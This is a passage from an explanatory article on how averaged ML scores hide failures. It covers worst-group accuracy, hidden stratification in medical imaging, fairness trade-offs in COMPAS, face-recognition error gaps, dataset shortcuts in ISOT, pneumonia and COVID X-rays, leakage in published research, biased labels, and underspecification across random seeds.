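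Idrissi and colleagues also found that much simpler methods came close to group DRO. Discarding examples until all groups were equally large gave 78.8% and cut each pass through the data from 39 minutes to 5. The exception was MultiNLI, where group DRO led by more than 8 points. Only a small proportion of MultiNLI's sentences contain negation words, and they suggest that fully balancing the groups is too drastic when the shortcut is this mild.

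Choosing a model by its worst-group accuracy requires group labels on the validation set, which many developers do not have. They always have class labels, and *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well those work instead. For models trained on six datasets, it compared several rules for when to stop training against an ideal rule that always picked the version of the model with the best worst-group accuracy.

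| Rule for choosing the version | Worst-group accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 |
| Highest average of the class accuracies | 2.7 |
| Highest F1 on the worst class | 5.1 |
| Highest overall AUC | 8.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 |

On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, selecting models by overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 30.9 points, while selecting them by worst-class accuracy lowered it by 0.4. Checking the worst class is an easy safeguard, and it probably works because the failing group often belongs to a rare class, as blond men do in CelebA.

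A high worst-group accuracy can also hide low precision. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. In CelebA's training set, for example, 1,387 men have blond hair and 66,874 do not. A model that is right on 90% of each group would correctly label 1,248 of the blond men, but it would also label 6,687 of the other men blond. Fewer than one in six of the men it labels blond would actually be blond.

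### Groups that nobody labelled

All of these methods work only if someone has already named the groups. In medicine, one label often covers several conditions that look different and carry different risks. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term hidden stratification for data that contain unrecognised subsets on which a model may perform poorly.

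Their clearest case is a model for detecting a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat the condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

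A chest drain shows that a doctor has already found and treated the collapsed lung. A hospital would want the model mainly to find untreated cases, which can be fatal. These made up only 20% of the collapsed lungs in the test set, so the overall score mostly measured performance on patients who had already been diagnosed.

The same thing can happen without a shortcut. A model for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of fractures overall. When a radiologist labelled the fractures by type, the model turned out to have found only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so the 90% is a rough figure, though Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the difference statistically significant.

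Labelling subtypes in advance, as with the hip fractures, catches only those the specialist thinks of. Reading through the errors, as with the collapsed lungs, can turn up surprises, but a reader may overlook a rare subset. Algorithms that search for failing groups automatically can help with both problems. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the standard practice of splitting results by recorded attributes cannot detect failures caused by image properties that nobody recorded.

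Training a model to protect known groups can make it perform worse on an unknown one. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, proved that any population of two or more groups contains at least one group for which leaving it out of group DRO has one of two results. Either ordinary training already meets the objective for the remaining groups as well as group DRO can, or group DRO has a solution that does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training does. The theorem does not imply that every omitted group suffers.

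Rough group labels can still be useful. Sagawa and colleagues reran their CelebA experiment without gender labels. They used whether the person wore lipstick as a substitute and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the original group labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

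Some recent methods need no group labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) applies a fixed disturbance to a trained model's training inputs and records which predictions flip. Predictions flip far more often for examples that contradict the shortcut, because the model has memorised those examples individually. Retraining with more weight on those examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

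### AUC, F1 and calibration

As the collapsed-lung model shows, AUC can hide a failing group because it is also an average, taken over pairs of one patient and one healthy person. Suppose 95% of the patients belong to a group with an AUC of 0.98 and 5% to a group with an AUC of 0.60, both measured against the same healthy people. The overall AUC, calculated as for model A, is then 0.961.

AUC can also miss a problem that appears only once the developer sets a threshold. If a model scores everyone in one group 0.2 too high, the ranking within that group does not change, so neither does the group's AUC. But more of the group's healthy members will score above the threshold and get false alarms.

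Large groups dominate F1 as well. CelebA's training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Suppose a model has 90% precision and finds 95% of the blond women but only 40% of the blond men. Its F1 is 0.91. Finding 95% of the men too, at the same precision, would raise its F1 only to 0.92.

A model that outputs probabilities is calibrated if, among all the people to whom it gives a 50% risk of an illness, half have it, and likewise for every other value. A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for each group. Suppose that, of the people given a 50% risk, 95% belong to a large group and 5% to a small one. If 52% of those in the large group and 12% of those in the small group are ill, the overall rate is 0.95 × 52% + 0.05 × 12% = 50%. The model then passes the overall check, but the risk it gives the small group's members is about four times their actual rate.

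### Faces

The public first heard of such gaps from face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They split the results by gender and skin tone together and found that the programs did worst on darker-skinned women.

Splitting results by one attribute at a time can miss a gap between groups defined by a combination of attributes. Suppose a program is right on 95% of lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women, but on 75% of lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men. If the four groups are equally large, its accuracy is 85% for men, women, lighter-skinned people and darker-skinned people.

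Face recognition is a different task, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. A false negative occurs when the program fails to match two photographs of one person, and a false positive occurs when it matches photographs of two different people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a study of both errors in 2019. It used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people and, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers.

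NIST's *FRTE Demographics* continues that work, with tables last updated on 5 March 2025. For false positives, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs overall. It then lists the lowest and highest false-positive rates for any combination of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, and the ratio between the two rates.

A single overall rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose the 50 combinations contribute equally to an overall rate of 3 in 100,000, and one of them has ten times the rate of each of the other 49. Members of that group would be wrongly matched about once in 3,900 comparisons, and everyone else about once in 39,000.

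The difference matters more when a program searches a database for one face. If it makes 1,000 separate comparisons with other members of the same group, the chance of at least one false match is about 22% at the higher rate and 2.5% at the lower. NIST confirms that such searches magnify the differences, but notes that some search algorithms do not make separate comparisons and need their own tests.

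The two kinds of error also have different causes. False negatives depend heavily on the quality of the photograph, which suffers when dark skin is poorly lit or the camera is at the wrong height for very tall or short people. False positives occur even with perfect pictures, when an algorithm gives one group's faces higher similarity scores than another's. NIST says a possible cause is that the training data contains too few examples of a group. Better cameras would therefore reduce the false negatives but not most of the false positives.

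Slides by NIST's Grother describe broad and lasting gains in face-recognition accuracy between 2017 and 2026, but list the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches as of March 2026. It also reports that regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, noting higher false-positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

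### When fairness criteria conflict

Developers who split their results by group still have to decide which measures should be equal across groups. COMPAS, a program that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend, set off a long dispute about this. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

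*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both were right, using data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The reason is that the base rate, the share of people who reoffend, was higher for the Black defendants (51%) than for the white ones (39%).

Let p be the base rate. If the program misses a share FNR of the reoffenders, it correctly flags a share p(1 − FNR) of the whole group. With a precision of PPV, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the share of people who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate:

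FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates have to differ. With a precision of 65% and a miss rate of 35% in both groups, the false-positive rate is 36% at a base rate of 51% and 22% at a base rate of 39%. A developer could equalise the false-positive rates only by letting the precision or the miss rate differ between the groups.

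Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who turn out positive (here, those who reoffend) have the same average score in both groups.
- People who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.

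All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. To prove this, let x be the average score of the positives and y that of the negatives, the same in both groups. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, and therefore p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. If x is less than 1, then p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x), which is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If x is 1, then y must be 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that if the conditions hold approximately, the base rates must be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

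The conflict therefore arises even with a well-built model, and it applies equally to human judges who assign risk scores. Which criterion to relax depends on what the scores are for. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty, people who would not have reoffended are treated more harshly on average if they belong to the group with the higher false-positive rate. When the rating brings extra help instead, those people receive more help on average. The base rates also need scrutiny, because "reoffending" in such data usually means a new arrest, and the police may not arrest equally guilty people at equal rates.

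### Averages over repeated attempts

Large language models can give different answers to the same question, so their scores also average over attempts. A score of 97% may mean that a model always fails on the same 3% of questions, or that it has a 3% chance of failing on any question. Someone who wants to automate a task needs to know which is true. In the first case, the model gets 97% of the questions right four times in a row, but in the second it does so for only 89% (0.97⁴). Over sixteen attempts, the second figure drops to 61%.

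Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *Humanity's First Exam*, using questions that most people find easy. One asks the model to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The test has 544 questions in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on it several times.

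The five best models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so each could do every task. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the top scorer as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between the score for succeeding at least once and the score for succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

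The failures are also unevenly spread across types of task. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than on text.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, most of them since superseded, got it wrong at least once in four tries. The test is therefore harder than a random sample of easy questions, and these figures should not be read as the failure rate on easy questions in general. The selection does not account for the gap between single tries and consistent success, because both figures come from the same questions.

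## When the test set repeats the flaw in the training data

Splitting a score by group exposes a shortcut only if the test set contains cases where the shortcut fails. The Waterbirds test set includes such cases by design. If the collected data has none, as in the example of cats by day and dogs by night, a random split cannot add them. A model that uses the shortcut then gets a perfect score on every group the developer can check.

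Some developers repeat the split several times and average the results, a procedure called cross-validation. That doesn't help here, because every split draws on the same collection.

### Error on the benchmark and error in use

Let f(x) be a model's answer for an input x, and y the right answer. The model has two error rates:

- benchmark error = P(f(x) ≠ y) for cases from the source that supplied the benchmark
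- error in use = P(f(x) ≠ y) for the cases the model meets once people rely on it.

A held-out test set estimates only a model's accuracy on cases like those in the benchmark. If a model scores 99% on 10,000 test cases, the 95% confidence interval for that accuracy extends about 0.2 percentage points either way. The interval applies to the model's accuracy in use only if the cases it is used on resemble those in the benchmark.

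A benchmark can therefore rank models in the wrong order. Suppose model A relies on a shortcut that gives the right answer in 99% of benchmark cases but only 60% of cases in deployment, while model B relies on the core feature and is right 90% of the time in both settings. Model A is 9 points ahead on the benchmark but 30 points behind in deployment. Collecting more test data from the same source would only make the estimate of the 9-point lead more precise.

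### An audit of a fake-news corpus

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines this problem in the ISOT corpus, which is widely used to train programs to detect fake news. The corpus has 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Researchers have often reported accuracies above 99% on it. But no publisher in the corpus has both real and fake articles, so a program that recognises the publisher can score as well as one that recognises falsehood.

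The first step tested whether a model needed the text of the articles. Each article comes with a subject tag, such as "politicsNews" or "left-news", and a classifier given only this tag reached an F1 of 1.000 because no tag appears in both classes.

The second step measured how much two other leaks contributed. A linear model, which adds up a weight for each word or pair of adjacent words, scored an F1 of 0.9935 using the title and body without the tag. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles appeared word for word in the training set. Removing both the name and the duplicates lowered F1 only to 0.9814, so none of the three obvious leaks is necessary for a very high score.

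To test whether the remaining signal came from a few telltale words, Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, and F1 was still 0.9263. The deleted words included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, and "video" and "getty", which are typical of web pages with embedded media and picture credits. Another model reached 0.9334 with only 543 training articles, 2% of the total. The two classes evidently differ in style throughout, so deleting words would not repair the corpus.

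As a control, Verma ran the whole procedure with randomly shuffled labels. The AUC was 0.497, which is chance level, so the high scores did not come from an error in the code.

One of the next tests used earlier articles for training and later ones for testing. Another used different subject tags for each, such as American politics for training and world news for testing. The table compares the best linear model with DistilBERT, a pretrained language model with about 66 million parameters. Average precision, shown in the table, measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones. It is calculated by going down the ranking, noting at each fake article what share of the articles so far are fake, and averaging those shares.

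| Test articles | Share that are fake | Linear model: F1 | Linear model: average precision | DistilBERT: F1 | DistilBERT: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 46.1% | 0.9905 | 0.9995 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| Later dates | 11.3% | 0.9774 | 0.9964 | 0.9922 | 0.9999 |
| New topics | 11.9% | 0.8067 | 0.9475 | 0.2592 | 0.8711 |

Testing on later articles hardly changed the results, probably because publishers kept the same house style. Developers often recommend a split by date as a more realistic test, but here it would not have revealed the fault.

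On new topics, the linear model's F1 fell by 18.4 points to 0.8067. It wrongly called about 5.5% of the real articles fake, up from 0.6%, and its recall fell from 98.8% to 95.0%. The share of fakes in the test set was also lower, at 11.9% instead of 46.1%. To separate the two effects, Verma discarded real articles at random until the original share was restored. F1 then rose to 0.9427, still 4.8 points below its original level. With the original error rates, the change in proportions alone would have lowered F1 only to about 0.973. Most of the fall came from the combination of a higher false-alarm rate and a larger share of real articles.

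Average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475, but this 5.2-point drop may overstate the loss of ranking ability, because average precision depends on the class proportions. Verma attributes the whole drop to worse ranking, on the grounds that the measure doesn't depend on a threshold. Proportions cannot explain all of the drop, because average precision stayed at 0.9964 on the later articles, where fakes were just as rare. AUC, which class proportions don't affect, also fell, from 0.9995 to 0.9872.

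DistilBERT did better than the linear model on the random split but much worse on new topics, where it misclassified about 77% of the real articles as fake. The validation articles came from the training topics, so its F1 on them was 0.9995 and a developer would have had no warning of the failure. The failure occurred in all five training runs, each with a different random seed. But the result comes from only one language model and one training recipe, so it doesn't establish that larger models usually depend more on such shortcuts.

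Articles with new subject tags also come partly from different outlets and collection times, so this test does not show which change lowered performance. The last test used a different corpus, LIAR, a set of short political statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact has rated. Verma used 1,267 of them. Models trained on ISOT had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57 on these statements, and all were less accurate than labelling every statement true, which would score 56.4%. The statements average 18 words and the ISOT articles about 415, so some of the failure may come from the difference in length. Even so, a model that had learned to recognise falsehood in general should have done better.

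### Pneumonia and the choice of hospital

Pooling medical data from several hospitals can create a similar shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied the same 112,120 X-rays that the collapsed-lung study used, and Mount Sinai Hospital supplied 42,396. The researchers kept 3,807 X-rays from a patient-care network in Indiana for an external test. According to the labels, which came from radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

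Knowing the hospital is therefore nearly enough to predict the label. About 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20.1% of those without. A program that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH one has an AUC of (1 + 0.915 − 0.201)/2 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test set for such a program that used nothing from the images.

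The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone, 0.733 on NIH's and 0.815 on Indiana's. Splitting the score by hospital reveals the problem here because, within one hospital, the shortcut is the same for every patient and the network cannot use it to rank them. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well on that hospital's X-rays, with AUCs of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH, so pooling the data had mostly inflated the score rather than made the model worse.

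To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each sample had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the rates at the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
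| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The sample with equal rates produced the lowest internal score and the highest external one. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences within the last column are uncertain. But the gap between internal and external AUC was statistically significant in all four samples with unequal rates and nearly absent in the sample with equal rates.

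A separate network could correctly identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would not have hidden the source, because on average 73% of the regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify it. Training on X-rays from only one hospital may not solve the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards, where the pneumonia rate was 41.1%, from those taken in the emergency department, where it was 32.8%. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only after inspecting the images manually.

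### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Mount Sinai and NIH each had patients with and without pneumonia. The developers of many early COVID-19 models instead took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reconstructed such models to find out what they had learned.

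DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 negatives from NIH. The second was meant to be fairer because both classes came from the Valencia region of Spain, but its negatives came from one hospital and its positives from several hospitals at a later time. The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. They report AUCs above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the training dataset, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on X-rays from the other dataset. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance.

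A drop like this could have other causes. Simpler networks might have been less prone to shortcuts, but their drop was just as large. The two datasets might have defined the disease differently, since the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. But counting only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 did not eliminate the drop.

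The researchers then took one positive and one negative X-ray and swapped the markers that show the left or right side. This raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the estimate.

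Testing at another hospital does not always expose a shortcut. The difference in patients' positions was partly the same in both datasets, so it may also account for some of the remaining external performance. A network could also recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, which would improve its performance wherever the infection rate differed between men and women. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

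Interviewed for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative cases. The pneumonia experiment suggests that the proportions should also be similar across hospitals, because both hospitals in that experiment had positive and negative cases and the networks still exploited the difference in proportions. Careful collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an open dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

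### Clues in the wording of test questions

People who write examples for a dataset can introduce a coincidence without noticing. The task in natural language inference is to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To build the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed paid workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

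In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, nobody can know whether a hypothesis follows from it, so the classifier should have done no better than guessing the most common label. It scored as follows.

| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
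| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

(Withholding evidence in this way is a partial-input test, as was giving a classifier only the subject tag in ISOT.)

The clues came from the workers' habits. A quick way to contradict a sentence is to add a negation, so "nobody" and "no" were signs of contradiction. "Sleeping" was another, because it conflicts with almost any activity. To write entailed hypotheses, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write neutral ones, they added a purpose or a cause, which made the sentences longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors"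 became typical of entailment in SNLI.

Gururangan and colleagues then checked whether stronger models, which had both sentences, used the same clues. They divided the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI the figures were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%. Its accuracy on the hard examples was still far better than guessing, so the model was probably using the premise as well, but the overall score made it look better at inference than it was.

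Deleting the easy examples would not solve the problem. If a developer removes the contradictions that contain "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the clues across labels. The fault extends beyond these two datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports a 2018 finding by Poliak and colleagues that hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets.

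### Leakage in published research

Duplicates and giveaway tags like those in ISOT are common in scientific work that uses machine learning. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome that arises from how researchers collect, sample or preprocess the data. Of the eight types it distinguishes, the first four come from failing to keep the training and test data apart, the fifth from unsuitable inputs, and the last three from a test set that does not match the scientific claim.

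| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers measure accuracy on the training examples. |
| Joint preprocessing | They fill in missing values using the whole dataset before splitting it. |
| Joint feature selection | They use the test cases when deciding which inputs to keep. |
| Duplicates | The same case is in both the training and the test set. |
| Illegitimate features | A model for predicting high blood pressure has the patient's blood-pressure drugs as an input. |
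| Temporal leakage | A model for predicting the future trains on data from after the test period. |
| Non-independence | Different images of the same patient are in both sets, though the claim is about new patients. |
| Sampling bias | A test set for diagnosing autism leaves out the borderline cases. |

Researchers can easily underestimate the effect of joint feature selection, because they may still train the model itself on the training cases only. Suppose they have 50 patients, half of them ill, and 1,000 inputs, each set by a coin flip. By chance, the best input will match the diagnosis in about 36 of the 50 patients. If the researchers choose that input using all 50 patients and then split them at random, it will be right for about 72% of the test patients on average, but for only 50% of new patients.

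Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly. They include sampling bias, which earlier classifications left out, because it has the same effect on the score. The pneumonia study is one of their examples of leakage. They don't count it as leakage when a result holds for the population that researchers made the claim about but not for a different one.

Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study was on predicting civil wars. Several papers in leading political-science journals had reported that complex models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All of these papers had leakage. The researchers on one paper had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, and those on another had used inputs that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

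In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields at its last update in May 2024. The list combines the findings of 41 separate reviews, so it does not give a rate for science as a whole. The share of affected papers varies widely between reviews, from 18 of 122 in one on neuroimaging to 156 of 171 in one on law and all 17 in one on satellite imaging. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they call the total a vast underestimate, partly because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, where many errors would be visible. *scicode-lint* (2026) cites a 2025 study by van de Mortel and van Wingen that found procedures consistent with leakage in 45% of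 the brain-imaging studies in a meta-analysis.

### When the labels are biased

Tests on new cases can reveal a shortcut only if the new labels are right. Developers often cannot measure what they want to predict, so they use something easier to measure as the label. If this substitute is biased in the same way everywhere, testing on data from more hospitals will not reveal the bias.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It was meant to find those with the greatest health needs. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, a natural choice because sicker people generally need more treatment. The researchers compared its scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients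 at one academic hospital.

The algorithm looked fair when its scores were compared with patients' costs. At the median risk score, Black patients' later costs averaged $5,147 and white patients' $4,995, and the costs were similar at other scores too. But at the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

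The reason is that the health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest discrimination, distrust, and barriers such as transport and work as possible causes. A program that predicted the same cost for all equally ill patients, and was right on average for the white ones, would overestimate the yearly costs of Black patients by about $1,800. A test against actual costs would count this as an error, and the developers could improve the score by lowering the predictions for Black patients. The commercial program made these lower predictions even though race was not an input, because its inputs included past costs and treatments, which reflect the same unequal spending.

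Splitting this program's results by race would not have exposed the bias as long as the label was cost, but changing the label did. The researchers trained new models on the same patients with different labels and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The cost model's group accounted for 16.5% of all costs and the other model's group for 12.1%, so a developer who judged the two models by cost would have preferred the cost model.

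The researchers also simulated replacing healthier white patients in the selected group with sicker Black patients until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But at the same risk score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and other health measurements.

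## Models with equal scores and different internal rules

Many models can score equally well on a test set, even one with accurate labels and no leakage. In the two-feature example, infinitely many pairs of weights fit the training data perfectly, and all but one use the shortcut.

### The set of near-best models

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give a precise definition of such a set. Let R(h) be the error rate of a model h on the available data, h₀ the model with the lowest error rate, and ε a small margin, such as one percentage point. The near-best models are those for which

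R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε.

The margin is there because a model that scores slightly worse on the available data may perform best in use. Small differences in score may also come from sampling error.

No score on the same data can reliably identify the model with the right rule, because metrics only compare answers with labels. If two models make mistakes on different cases, a second metric may rank one above the other based on those mistakes, but it doesn't measure how the models reached their correct answers. If two models give the same answers on all data from one source, more test data from that source would not separate them.

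D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days D for which they stay infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal only that difference. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the rate is 0.2 per day, and with β = 0.7 and D = 2 it is also 0.2. The share of the population infected at the peak, however, is

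1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD),

which is 30% for the first pair and 4.5% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting algorithm happened to start.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so changing the seed is an easy way to sample several near-best models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more images. These copies differed only in the random choices made in the last stage of training.

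They then ran stress tests, which check a model on cases that the ordinary test set lacks. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as pixelation to the ordinary test pictures, and ObjectNet shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
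| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Each version of the test has 50,000 pictures, so chance would explain a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures also did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones.

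D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures that occur because a shortcut predicts the training labels better than the core feature does. In that case, all copies should fail in about the same way. Here they failed to different degrees, so the seed determined something the training data had left open. But the drop in average accuracy, from 75.9% to 19.7% on pixelated pictures, is much larger than the differences between copies. Underspecification therefore explains why some copies do worse than others, but not most of the drop.

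The medical results are similar but rest on less data. One experiment used ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the copies' AUCs varied more on a fifth type than on the standard test set. The fifth type had only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test indicated that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the greater variation (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had similar calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic with the fifth camera could not have learned from the standard test which copy's risk estimates to trust.

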